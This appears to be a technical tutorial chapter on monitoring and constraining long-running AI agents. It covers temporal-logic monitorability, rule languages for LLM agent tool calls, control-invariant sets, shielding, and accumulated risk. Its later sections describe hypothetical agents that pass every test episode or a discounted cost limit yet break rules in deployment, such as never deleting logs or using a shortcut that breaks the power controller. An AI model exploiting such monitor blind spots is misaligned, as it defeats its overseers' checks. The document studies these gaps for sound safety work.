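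For any LTL formula, Bauer and colleagues construct the smallest deterministic finite-state machine that gives these verdicts at the earliest possible step. They built these machines for a collection of rules that engineers had written for real systems, and almost all of the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

The machine for Rule B has a single state, and its verdict is always "not yet known", because any prefix may be followed by either an answer or an ignored alert. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same rule, "every request is eventually followed by an answer", as its example of a rule that cannot be decided by finite observation.

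Under the usual definition, from Pnueli and Zaks (2006), a rule is *monitorable* after a given prefix if some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". Rule B, GF backup and FG ¬over are not monitorable after any prefix. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020), Bauer and colleagues found that 44% of the formulas in their experiments were not monitorable.

Bauer and colleagues point out that some monitorable rules are neither safety nor guarantee properties. One example is the rule that either the disk is never full or the agent calls an engineer at some point. This rule is monitorable because a call to an engineer makes it true, and such a call can come after any prefix.

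Monitorability in this sense is a weak guarantee, however. If the company joins Rules A and B into one rule, the combined rule is monitorable because the disk may fill up and violate it. But if an agent keeps the disk free and ignores every alert, the verdict stays at "not yet known" forever. Aceto and colleagues therefore distinguish stronger guarantees. *Partial* monitorability requires a monitor to detect either all violations or all satisfactions. Rule A qualifies because a monitor can detect every violation, and "make a first backup" qualifies because a monitor can detect every satisfaction. The combined rule does not qualify. A still stronger guarantee requires a correct verdict on every run. "Make a backup within the first 100 steps" meets this requirement because the verdict is known by step 100.

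A monitor can't conclude that an agent will repeat a cycle forever just because it has done so many times. Bauer and colleagues explain that a monitor usually sees only a few variables, so two steps that look the same may hide different internal states, and the loop may not continue. Even if the server agent has gone through the same cycle for a month with the same alert open, an answer may still come. Loops are stronger evidence in *model checking*, where software examines a complete model of the system, because a finite system that returns to an earlier state can repeat the loop forever.

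### Stating endless rules with LTLf+

Even a rule that no monitor can decide needs an exact statement if anyone is to prove it or train an agent to follow it. Aminof and colleagues introduced a language for this in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024). It keeps the finite-trace formulas of LTLf and puts a quantifier over prefixes in front of them. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives the grammar in one line:

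Ψ ::= ∀φ | ∃φ | ∀∃φ | ∃∀φ | Ψ ∨ Ψ | Ψ ∧ Ψ | ¬Ψ

Here φ is an LTLf formula. The quantifiers mean that φ holds on every prefix (∀), on some prefix (∃), on infinitely many prefixes (∀∃) or on all but finitely many (∃∀). They correspond to Manna and Pnueli's four basic classes:

- Rule A: ∀(G ¬full)
- The agent makes a first backup: ∃(F backup)
- Backups never stop: ∀∃(F (backup ∧ last))
- Power use settles under the cap: ∃∀(F (¬over ∧ last))
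- Rule B: ∀∃(G (alert → F answer))

The formula inside the brackets for Rule B is the one that kept switching between true and false in the trace above. On an endless run, it may be false at any number of steps, as long as it is also true at infinitely many.

When alerts are named, ∀∃ would require infinitely many moments at which no alert is open. The earlier agent that is always one alert behind never has such a moment, although it eventually handles every alert. If there are only finitely many types of alert, one can write a separate ∀∃ formula for each type and join them with "and".

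LTLf+ can express exactly the same rules as LTL. Aminof and colleagues proved this without giving a way to translate between the two, and Weinhuber and colleagues gave the first translation from LTL to LTLf+ in August 2026. Their method first uses an existing technique to rewrite the formula in a normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative contains a guess about which awaited events happen infinitely often and which conditions eventually hold for good, along with a simplified version of the rule that is correct if the guess is. The method then translates each piece into LTLf+.

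In the second stage, one can't simply put the LTLf version of a pattern under the ∀∃ quantifier. Consider the pattern "the agent restarts a server, and from the next step on checks it at every step until it makes a backup". Suppose the agent restarts a server at step 1, checks it at step 2, makes a backup at step 3 and then does nothing more. The pattern occurs only once, but every prefix of three or more steps contains it, so infinitely many prefixes satisfy the formula.

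Requiring the pattern to finish at the last step of the prefix fixes this case but not every case. If the agent restarts a server once and then runs both a check and a backup at every later step, that one restart gives a pattern that can finish at any of those later steps. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore count only the earliest step at which each occurrence can finish. Each starting step then has only one end, so infinitely many prefixes qualify exactly when the pattern starts infinitely often.

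This second stage takes linear time, but the normal form it starts from can be exponentially longer than the original formula. For a formula of length n, the full translation to a deterministic automaton can produce about 2^(2^n) states, up to constants in the exponent. Earlier translations have the same worst case, which no method can avoid. The advantage of this one is that it can use finite automata for most of the construction. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented it on top of Spot but leave its practical use to future work.

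PPLTL+ applies the same quantifiers to formulas that refer only to the past. "No alert is open" becomes a statement about what has happened since the last alert. The automata for such formulas are at most exponentially large, compared with doubly exponential for LTLf.

### Adding a deadline

None of this lets a monitor catch an agent that neglects its alerts. The usual repair is to set a deadline. Bombardelli and Tonetta (2023), in *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces*, define "eventually within n steps" as an abbreviation:

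F≤n φ = φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ ∨ … (up to n uses of X)

With a deadline of 60 steps, Rule B becomes G (alert → F≤60 answer), which is a safety property. If an alert arrives at step 400 and the agent has not answered by step 460, the rule is false and no later answer can change that. In the simple version of the rule, where one answer deals with all open alerts, the monitor needs only 62 states: one for no open alerts, 60 for the age of the oldest open alert, and one for a missed deadline.

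Every run that meets the deadline satisfies the original Rule B, but a run can satisfy Rule B and still miss the deadline, as when the agent answers at step 461. Changing the deadline would not make the two rules equivalent. If the agent takes one step to answer the first alert, two for the second, three for the third, and so on, it answers every alert but eventually misses any fixed deadline.

Few companies would want that agent, so the deadline is arguably closer to what they meant by "eventually". But it also rules out runs they might accept, such as one where an alert about a broken fan stays open for two days while a spare part is in the post. A missed deadline is therefore a reason to look into the case, but it does not prove that the agent will never answer.

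In some systems the time limit follows from the design. Bombardelli and Tonetta describe a program that reads a sensor every five steps and raises an alarm if two successive readings are the same. If the sensor fails permanently, two readings follow within ten steps, so the alarm provably comes within ten steps of the fault. A car that must brake within two steps of an emergency signal has a similar physical basis for its limit. For the server agent, someone has to choose the limit. If it is in hours rather than steps, the rule also needs a logic with clocks, and Bauer and colleagues construct three-valued monitors for one such logic.

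Other recurrence properties can be repaired the same way. For example, "backups never stop" can become "at least one backup in every 1,000 steps". A persistence property needs a specific starting step, as in "power use stays under the cap from step 5,000 on".

A deadline can still be pending when a test stops. In a 1,000-step episode, an alert at step 980 is not overdue at the end, and a three-valued monitor correctly returns "not yet known". In LTLf, the result again depends on the choice between the strong and the weak next. Bombardelli and Tonetta use a weak semantics for finite traces, in which all basic facts count as true once the trace has ended. If an infinite trace satisfies a formula, all its prefixes then satisfy it too. But Rule B without a deadline also passes on every finite trace, including one in which the agent ignores all its alerts.

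### Rule languages for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model acts mostly through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a program such as a database query. Since late 2025, several groups have published languages for writing temporal rules about these calls. They designed the languages for tasks such as handling a refund or booking a trip, and they all assume that the session will end.

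*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a language with five basic forms. *Forall* and *Exists* concern single calls. For instance, *Forall* can forbid any deletion of a certain folder. *Before* means that one call requires another earlier, *After* means that one call requires another later, and *Seq* means that two calls must both occur, in a given order. A typical *After* rule is that whenever the agent opens a file, it must later close the same file. This rule has the form of Rule B with named alerts.

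Rules in this language apply to traces with a special end event, which must occur at some point and then lasts forever. De Giacomo and colleagues analysed the same kind of padding. While a session is still open, a trace complies if at least one continuation satisfies the rule. Kamath and colleagues considered requiring every continuation to satisfy it, but judged this too strict because a bad continuation might never happen. An agent with an open file therefore complies at every step. The language has a separate end event for sessions that stop in an error state, where the finished trace may not comply.

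In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), rules are LTL formulas with finite-trace semantics, plus limits on the arguments of each call. A trace ends when the agent makes a call named "done". In the paper's travel example, the agent must not book a trip before checking the distance, and it must eventually make a successful booking. *MENTOR* calls the second kind of requirement an *open duty* until the agent has met it, and the agent may not call "done" while any duty is open. In these terms, every open alert would be an open duty for the server agent. But an agent in a continuing deployment never calls "done", so it never reaches a point by which it must have met its duties.

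*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) represents each rule as a *contract*, with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. Both are LTLf formulas. While the session is open, a contract is FAIL if every finite continuation violates the guarantee, IDLE if every finite continuation violates the assumption, and ACTIVE otherwise. For a rule with the form of Rule B, the contract stays ACTIVE after an unanswered request and becomes FAIL if the session ends without a response. Xiao and colleagues warn that ACTIVE does not mean the agent has done everything required of it.

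They also prove that, as long as the assumption holds, checks during a session find the same violations as checks at its end if the guarantee is a safety property. For Rule B the two checks can give different results. If the session never ends, only the check during the session can run, and it never finds a violation of Rule B. Their language can also limit running totals, such as the number of calls to a tool. These totals cover the whole session, so the total for a limit like Rule C would reset only when a new session began.

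All three languages count a rule as violated when no finite continuation of the run can satisfy it, whereas Bauer and colleagues consider infinite continuations. No finite run can satisfy the maintenance rota, so all three would treat it as broken from the start, while a three-valued monitor would report "not yet known". The company therefore could not use any of the three languages to supervise an agent that was following the rota correctly.

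A deadline makes it possible to detect a missed answer before the session ends, but its meaning depends on what counts as a step. In Xiao and colleagues' language, each position in the trace is one action by the agent, so "within 60 steps" means within 60 of the agent's own actions. An agent that stops acting can therefore leave an alert open for a year without missing the deadline.

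## Can an agent pass every episode and still fail in a long run?

Yes, an agent can do this in two ways. It may end every test in a state that would cause trouble later, but the reset clears that state before the trouble appears. Or it may carry a risk that is too small to show up in tests but grows large over a long deployment. An agent can break Rule A, that the disk must never be full, in either way. Because Rule A is a safety property, a monitor will detect when the disk fills up, but by then it is too late to prevent the violation.

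### A disk that fills up after the test

Suppose the server agent's logs grow by 1 GB per step on a 1,500 GB disk, and each 1,000-step test episode starts with an empty disk. An agent that never deletes anything ends every episode with 500 GB free. It keeps Rule A and passes every test. In deployment, the disk isn't reset, so it is full at step 1,500.

More tests of this kind would not reveal the problem, and longer tests would reveal it only if they lasted at least 1,500 steps. If the testers had started with 750 GB free, the agent would have failed at step 750, so the starting state matters as much as the length. Training can even encourage the fault. If deleting logs takes time that could earn reward, deleting them brings no benefit within 1,000 steps, so the policy with the highest reward never deletes.

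Now suppose the agent can start a clean-up that takes 50 steps. The logs keep growing meanwhile, and the clean-up frees space only in its last step, after which at least 1,000 GB is free. A clean-up started with 50 GB free finishes just in time, with 1 GB left after 49 steps, but with 49 GB free it would be too late, because the disk would be full after 49 steps. So once less than 50 GB is free and no clean-up is under way, the agent can no longer stop the disk from filling up, although it has not yet broken a rule. The agent that never deletes reaches this point at step 1,451, but it would still pass a test of 1,480 steps because the disk isn't full by then.

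Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, call a state *feasible* if it breaks no constraint now, and *viable* if some choice of future actions also keeps every later state feasible. A disk with 49 GB free and no clean-up under way is feasible but not viable. A three-valued monitor would still report "not yet known" for Rule A, because it allows for continuations in which the disk suddenly empties. Recognising in advance that the rule will be broken requires a model of how the disk behaves.

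### Control-invariant sets

Let f(x, u) be the next state when the agent takes action u in state x. A set S of allowed states is *control-invariant* if

for every x in S there is an action u such that f(x, u) is also in S.

An agent that starts in S can therefore stay in S forever by choosing an action at each step that keeps it there. If the next state is partly random, every state the action could lead to must be in S.

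For the server agent, the following states form such a set:

- No clean-up is under way, and at least 50 GB is free.
- A clean-up has k steps left, and at least k GB is free.

With more than 50 GB free, the agent can wait a step and stay in the set. With exactly 50 GB free, it must start a clean-up, and the first step leaves it with 49 GB free and 49 steps to go. Each clean-up step before the last reduces the free space by 1 GB and the remaining steps by one. The last step frees at least 1,000 GB.

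This is also the largest control-invariant set, because every state outside it leads to a full disk whatever the agent does. An elimination procedure can find the set. It starts with all states in which the disk is not full and removes those from which every action fills the disk. It then removes those from which every action leads to a full disk or an already removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the example this takes 49 rounds, and the remaining states are exactly the viable ones.

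### Why safe planning can continue

In *model predictive control*, a controller computes the best plan for the next N steps, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again (Fink, 2021, *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*). The method has *recursive feasibility* if a valid plan now guarantees a valid plan at every later step.

A planner that checks only its own N steps may lack this property. Suppose the server agent plans 20 steps ahead and avoids clean-ups as long as it can. With 21 GB free, doing nothing still leaves 1 GB after 20 steps, so the plan looks safe. One step later, with 20 GB free, no valid plan exists. The agent's last chance to save the disk was 29 steps earlier.

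The standard remedy is to require each plan to end in a control-invariant set S. The proof that this works is short:

1. Suppose the current plan has actions u(0), …, u(N−1), passes only through allowed states and ends in a state x(N) in S.
2. The agent carries out u(0) and arrives at x(1), as planned.
3. The remaining actions u(1), …, u(N−1) still lead from x(1) through allowed states to x(N).
4. Because S is control-invariant, some action u leads from x(N) to another state in S.
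5. So u(1), …, u(N−1), u is a valid plan of N steps that ends in S, and the argument repeats.

The 20-step planner would then start its clean-up by the time free space fell to 50 GB. Step 2 of the proof assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly. If the logs sometimes grow by 3 GB in one step, the agent needs a set with a margin for that growth.

A long enough horizon can also work without an end condition, and in the example 50 steps would be enough. However, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that the length needed is generally unknown, and that the required horizon may take too long to compute. Wiltz and colleagues give conditions under which a finite prediction can show that a state is viable. The designer needs to know some states from which the system can stay safe forever with a margin, and a time within which the system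 can reach one of them from anywhere. If a plan stays within the constraints and reaches one of these states in that time, its starting state is viable.

Their example is a vehicle that cannot stop and has to avoid a round obstacle. If its smallest turning circle has radius r, any position more than 2r plus a margin from the obstacle is a suitable known state, because the vehicle can drive in circles there forever. For the server agent, a disk with 1,000 GB free would serve the same purpose, and the agent can reach that state within 50 steps.

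The choice of S affects performance. The smallest choice is often a single state in which the system can rest, but Fink notes that a small end set also leaves fewer starting states with a valid plan. Lunardi and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to end every plan at rest. It never failed, but its objective value (lower is better) was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with roughly 15% to 18% for planners with larger, learned end sets.

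### What the set does not guarantee

From any state in a control-invariant set, some policy can stay safe, but the deployed policy may not. The agent that never deletes its logs, for example, starts well inside the set and leaves it at step 1,451. Anyone who relies on such a set therefore needs either a way to override the agent or a proof that the agent's own policy stays safe.

One way to override it is *model predictive shielding*, which Lunardi and colleagues describe. Before each action, a program simulates what would happen if the agent took the action and a simple backup policy then took over. The agent may go ahead if the backup policy would safely reach a known control-invariant set; otherwise, the backup policy acts instead. For the server agent, the backup policy could be "start a clean-up now". With 51 GB free, the agent may wait. With 50 GB free, waiting would leave 49 GB, which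 is too little for the backup policy to succeed, so the backup policy starts the clean-up immediately.

The backup policy needs no separate proof, since the shield checks it at every step. The known set can also be very small. But the simulations may have to run far ahead, and an agent that ignores safety may trigger the backup often and get little work done. Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, add that finding a backup policy and its small set is about as hard as finding a large control-invariant set.

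A proof that the deployed policy is safe forever needs a *forward-invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves while that policy chooses the actions. If the set contains no unsafe states, every run that starts in it stays safe. An agent that starts a clean-up whenever 100 GB or less is free has such a safe set, and it includes every viable state. The agent that never deletes has no such set, because it fills the disk from any starting state.

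Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, searched for forward-invariant sets for neural-network controllers. They treated the controllers as fixed, as a regulator would have to. An existing verification program can prove that a controlled system maps every state in a box to a state in the same box. Forward-invariant sets are rarely boxes, so Song and colleagues trained a second, invertible network to change the coordinates until a box fitted, then ran the program in the new coordinates.

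They found proven sets for all 45 controllers they tried, while an adapted version of an earlier method found none. For 40 controllers that balanced a pendulum or a pole on a cart, the sets were between 3.7% and 150% of the size experts had wanted. For five controllers of a simplified aircraft with a six-dimensional state, the sets were only about 0.02% of that size, and the guarantee covers only runs that start inside the set. The controllers were also tiny, with at most 128 neurons each.

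### Computing and learning safe sets

According to Lunardi and colleagues, computing control-invariant sets exactly is generally intractable for systems with nonlinear dynamics, which include most robots. An approximation that contains an unviable state is unsafe to rely on, and even one that contains only viable states might not be control-invariant.

For the server agent, suppose an engineer keeps only the states with at least 200 GB free and no clean-up under way. All of these states are viable. But from exactly 200 GB, waiting leaves 199 GB free and starting a clean-up puts one under way, so both actions lead outside the set. The proof of recursive feasibility therefore fails at step 4.

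Lunardi and colleagues propose weaker conditions that such sets may still meet. A set is *K-step control-invariant* if, from each of its states, the system can return to the set in exactly K steps without breaking a constraint on the way. The engineer's set meets this condition for K = 50, because a clean-up started from any of its states ends with at least 1,000 GB free. A planner can then stay safe by requiring some state along its plan, not always the last, to lie in the set.

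Such arguments are easy to get wrong. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier proof that allowed the number of steps before the return to differ from state to state. The planner could then keep changing which state it will pass through, so the return might never fit within its horizon. The 2026 paper corrects this error.

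An approximation is more likely to qualify as one of the weaker sets than as an ordinary one, but the weaker sets are just as hard to compute exactly. Lunardi and colleagues therefore add a *safe abort*, which needs only a set of states from which the system can stop within a fixed number of steps. If planning fails, the robot follows its last valid plan into that set and then takes a precomputed path to a stop.

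Exact certificates are possible for small systems. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, divide the state space into boxes and use the method of elimination described above. They keep a box only if they can prove that a single action takes every state in it into the remaining boxes, and they split any box that fails this test into smaller ones. A similar procedure finds boxes that are certainly outside the largest control-invariant set, and the rest stay undetermined. Both of their examples have two-dimensional states. The computation took under 4 seconds for keeping a car in its lane, and from 80 seconds to 34 minutes, depending on the resolution, for navigating a turbulent flow. The certificates apply to a neural network's model of the car or the flow, so they may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

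Finer grids quickly become impractical in higher dimensions. A grid with 1,024 cells per side has about a million cells in two dimensions and about 10^18 in six. For larger systems, researchers therefore train a neural network to recognise the set from examples, but they lose the guarantee by doing so.

Lunardi and colleagues trained a network to learn such a set for four joints of a robot arm, which have an eight-dimensional state. Generating 600,000 training points and training the network took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine. They then ran 400 simulations per method, in which the arm had to reach a target near obstacles. Almost 70% of the runs failed with a 15-step horizon and no end condition. Their best method failed in under 2% of runs with a 45-step horizon, a learned set, a safety margin above 30% and the safe abort. In earlier work on a three-joint arm, Fontanari and colleagues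 solved several planning problems in parallel, each with a different step of the plan in the learned set. They completed up to 21% more tasks than with a single problem.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, scaled up to a 14-dimensional system, a seven-joint arm. Their network estimates, for each state, how close the arm would ever come to breaking a constraint under the best possible control. Each plan must end in a state with a good enough estimate. They prove recursive feasibility for exact values, but not for the network's estimates. In simulation, 80% to 88% of runs were collision-free, depending on the planning horizon, compared with 53% to 84% without the end condition. On the real arm, 8 of 10 runs were safe, compared with 3 for ordinary planning and 4 for a filter that corrected unsafe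 actions.

Most failures in the simulations came from the planner rather than from an imperfect set. In 72 of the 83 failed runs, the planner did not find a plan that met the end condition, even though the arm was still inside the learned set. Recursive feasibility guarantees that a valid plan exists, but not that the software will find it in time.

All these results come from short runs. Each of Lunardi and colleagues' simulations lasts 800 steps, or four seconds. An arm that did such tasks back to back for an hour would attempt 900, and at a 2% failure rate it would fail 18 of them.

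### How small risks add up

Risks per episode add up over a deployment in the same way as risks per step add up over an episode. With an independent risk p of breaking Rule A in each episode, the chance of at least one failure in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has a probability p of failing in each episode, and failures are independent, its chance of failing at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%, yet the same agent would have a 90% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a failure. As n grows, (1 − p)^n shrinks to zero for any p above zero, so any fixed risk leads to failure with probability 1 if the run never ends.

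The outcome can be different if the risk falls over time. If p(i) is the risk of failure in episode i, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum p(1) + p(2) + … over all episodes. If that sum is 1%, the agent has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

One schedule with this property allows a risk of

p(i) = 0.01 / (i × (i + 1))

in episode i. This equals 0.01 × (1/i − 1/(i + 1)), so when we add up the first n terms, everything cancels except 0.01 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). The total never exceeds 1%. The agent may take a risk of 1 in 200 in the first episode, 1 in 11,000 in the tenth and about 1 in 100 million in the thousandth.

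Even if the risk per episode shrinks towards zero, an agent may have no chance of surviving every episode. With p(i) = 0.001/i, for example, the risk shrinks towards zero but its sum grows without limit. If the episodes are independent, the probability of surviving them all is then zero, because 1 − p is at most e^(−p), and the product of these factors is at most e to the power of minus the sum. The table shows the chance of at least one failure under each schedule.

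| Episodes so far | 0.001 in every episode | 0.001/i in episode i | 0.01/(i(i + 1)) in episode i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.29% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.52% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.97% | 1.0% |
| no end | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

Under the middle schedule, the agent is certain to fail eventually in theory, but the chance that it fails within the first billion episodes is only about 2%. For a server that the company will replace in ten years, the total risk over those ten years is more useful than the risk over an infinite run.

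Tests cannot confirm that an agent follows the last schedule. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below 3/n. Confirming a risk below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million episodes without a failure. Showing that a risk is very low therefore requires an argument about how the system works. A control-invariant set provides one, because as long as the model is right and the agent stays in the set, the risk is zero at every step and the sum of the risks never grows.

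Some risks stay the same over time, whatever the agent does. If a hardware fault has the same small probability of filling the disk at any time, the probability of keeping Rule A forever is zero under every policy.

### When episodes are not independent

The upper limit given by the sum holds however the episodes depend on each other, but a fixed risk per episode does not always lead to certain failure. Suppose half of the agents the company could end up with never fail, and the other half have a risk of 0.002 per episode. An agent picked at random still has a risk of 0.001 in any given episode, but its chance of failing within 1,000 episodes is 43% rather than 63%, and that chance never rises above 50% however long the agent runs.

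What decides the outcome is the *conditional* risk h(i), the probability of a failure in episode i given that there has been none so far. The probability of surviving n episodes is always

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

If h(i) never falls below some fixed positive number, failure is certain in the long run, even if the episodes aren't independent. In the example with two kinds of agent, h(i) falls because each episode without a failure makes it more likely that the company has the good kind.

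Dependence can also make deployment riskier than the tests suggest. The agent that never deletes its logs has zero risk of failing in a test episode. In deployment, its first 1,000 steps are equally safe, but it starts the next 1,000 with a full disk and is certain to fail, so h(1) = 0 and h(2) = 1. Multiplying a risk measured after resets is therefore justified only if the state at the end of one stretch of deployment doesn't affect the risk in the next.

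### Failures per demand and per hour

Engineers who design safety equipment have long used separate measures for occasional and continuous operation. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, limits the average probability of a dangerous failure *on demand*. For one that has to act more often or all the time, it limits the average frequency of dangerous failures *per hour*. Each of the standard's four safety integrity levels has a range for both measures.

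| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. If a function fails once in 1,000 demands and there is one demand a year, it is on the border between levels 2 and 3. With one demand an hour, it fails about once every six weeks and does not reach even level 1.

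A risk per episode is like a risk per demand in that the hourly failure rate also depends on how many episodes fit into an hour. If each of the server agent's steps takes a minute, an episode lasts 16.7 hours, and a risk of 0.001 per episode amounts to 6 × 10^-5 failures per hour, which is six times the upper limit for level 1.

Even the figure per demand depends on regular maintenance. Full tests that find and repair hidden faults work much like real resets. If a simple device develops such faults at a constant rate λ and the time between tests is T, the average probability that it is broken when needed is about λT/2. With one fault per million hours and a test every year, this is 0.0044, which is in the range for level 2. With a test every ten years, it is about 0.044, and the device drops to level 1.

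These figures cover random hardware faults. The standard deals with design faults, including those in software, mainly through requirements on how people develop and check the system. This makes sense because a design fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return, so the calculation can't treat those failures as independent. Most of an AI agent's failures are arguably of this kind, so a constant rate per hour describes them only roughly at best.

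### Almost-sure constraints

The strictest kind of limit allows no risk at all. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study agents that must satisfy

P(D(1) + D(2) + … ≤ Δ) = 1,

where D(t) is 1 if step t causes damage and 0 if not, and Δ is a budget for the whole run. "Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability 1". With Δ = 0, this is a rule like Rule A. With Δ = 25, it is Rule C read literally and applied to the whole run. A schedule of risks with a finite sum does not meet such a constraint, because it still leaves some chance of failure.

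Limits on expected damage allow much more variation between runs. In Castellano and colleagues' example, an agent can repeatedly go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If damage must almost surely stay within 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is still 5, but about a third of runs exceed it.

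The example also shows that the agent needs memory. It has to choose in only one state, so a policy that depends only on the current state treats the first visit and the sixth the same way. The only such policy that is sure to stay within the budget always goes right and gets no reward. Castellano and colleagues prove that adding one number to the state, the remaining budget, is enough. The server agent would have to track how many of its 25 steps over the power cap it has left.

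They then compute the smallest budget k(s, a) with which the agent can safely take action a in state s:

k(s, a) = the largest value, over all possible next states s′, of [damage on the way to s′ + the smallest k(s′, a′) over all actions a′].

The damage term is 1 if the transition to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from k = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the correct values. An agent satisfies the constraint exactly when it never takes an action whose k(s, a) exceeds its remaining budget.

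The formula depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are, which makes it fairly easy to learn. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, each state-action pair needs about 1/μ samples times a logarithmic factor. With 100 states, 5 actions, μ = 0.01 and 99% confidence, 1,612 samples per pair are enough. If some transitions have a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the number rises to about 1.6 million. Ignoring likelihood also makes the constraint very strict, since a disaster with a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as much as a likely one.

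Castellano and colleagues assume that every run eventually reaches an end state, whatever the agent does. A continuing deployment has no end state, and its damage budget never refills. Suppose that some policy still keeps total damage within Δ with probability 1. Consider a possible history in which the agent has already suffered the most damage it ever can under this policy. No further damage can occur under the policy after that point, so the states the agent can still reach form a control-invariant set without damage. If Rule C allows 25 steps over the cap in the agent's whole life, the agent can be sure of keeping the rule only if there are states from which it can hold power use under the cap forever.

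## What do limits on discounted cost and on average cost each allow?

Rule C is about how often power use exceeds the cap, so the company probably doesn't mean a lifetime total of 25 steps. But in a continuing deployment, any constant rate of violations adds up to an infinite total. Researchers have two standard ways to get a finite number from an endless series of costs. Discounting gives later costs less and less weight, and averaging takes the long-run cost per step. A limit on either permits behaviour that most people would call a clear breach of Rule C.

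### Discounted and average cost

As before, c(t) is 1 if power use is over the cap at step t and 0 if not, but the steps are now numbered from 0. The *discounted cost* is

E[c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + γ³ c(3) + …]

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The *average cost* is the limit, as T grows, of

E[c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T − 1)] / T.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps, so an agent that is always over the cap has a discounted cost of 100. The first 100 steps account for 63% of the total weight, and the first 500 for more than 99%.

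Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe another way to read the formula. Suppose an outside event ends the run with probability 1 − γ after each step. The run is then still going at step t with probability γ^t, so the discounted cost equals the expected undiscounted total cost before the run ends. A limit on discounted cost in an endless run is therefore equivalent to a limit on expected total cost in episodes of random length, which last 100 steps on average if γ = 0.99. This is a sensible model for an agent that someone might shut down at any moment, but it is less accurate if the chance of a shutdown depends on what the agent does. When there is no such risk, Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor *artificial*.

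The average cost needs no discount factor, but it does not always exist. If the agent is over the cap for 1 step, under it for 2, over it for 4, under it for 8 and so on, the share of steps over the cap so far keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. This can't happen in a model with finitely many states if the agent's choices depend only on the current state.

### Converting Rule C into a discounted limit

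Many learning algorithms work only with discounted costs, so developers have to convert their limits. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give a formula for this. Let d_rate be the permitted share of bad steps in an episode of N steps. If the bad steps fall evenly over the episode, each step has an expected cost of d_rate, and the discounted cost is

d = d_rate × (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) = d_rate × (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ).

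When N is large, γ^N is close to zero, so the limit is roughly the permitted rate times the effective horizon. Ma and colleagues allowed dangerous actions on 10% of steps and used γ = 0.99, so their limit was 10. For Rule C, the rate is 0.025 and N is 1,000, which makes the limit almost exactly 2.5.

The simplification fails if the effective horizon is as long as the episode. With γ = 0.999 and N = 1,000, the full formula gives 15.8, while the simplified one gives 25.

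The assumption that costs are spread evenly matters more. An agent that is over the cap only for the first 25 steps of an episode satisfies Rule C, but its discounted cost is 22.2, nearly nine times the limit of 2.5. To stay under that limit, it could be over the cap on at most three of those steps. By contrast, an agent that is over the cap for the whole second half of the episode, 500 steps, has a discounted cost of only 0.65, which is within the limit.

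### What passes each limit

In a continuing deployment, an agent that goes over the cap at step 500 and stays there forever has a discounted cost of 0.99^500 / 0.01, or about 0.66. This is roughly a quarter of the limit, although the agent's average cost is 1, the highest possible. It could go over the cap as early as step 368 and still meet the limit. A larger γ only makes the agent wait longer. With γ = 0.999 and the corresponding limit of 25, it would have to wait until step 3,688.

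An agent without a clock can fail in the same way. Suppose it uses a shortcut that has a 1 in 4,000 chance at each step of breaking the power controller, after which power use stays over the cap for good. Its discounted cost is about 2.4, so it passes the discounted limit. But the controller will eventually break, after just under three days on average if a step takes a minute, so the average cost is again 1. For any γ below 1, an agent can pass the discounted limit if its chance of breaking the controller is small enough. This agent would have failed the original 1,000-step test, because it would have about 115 bad steps on average.

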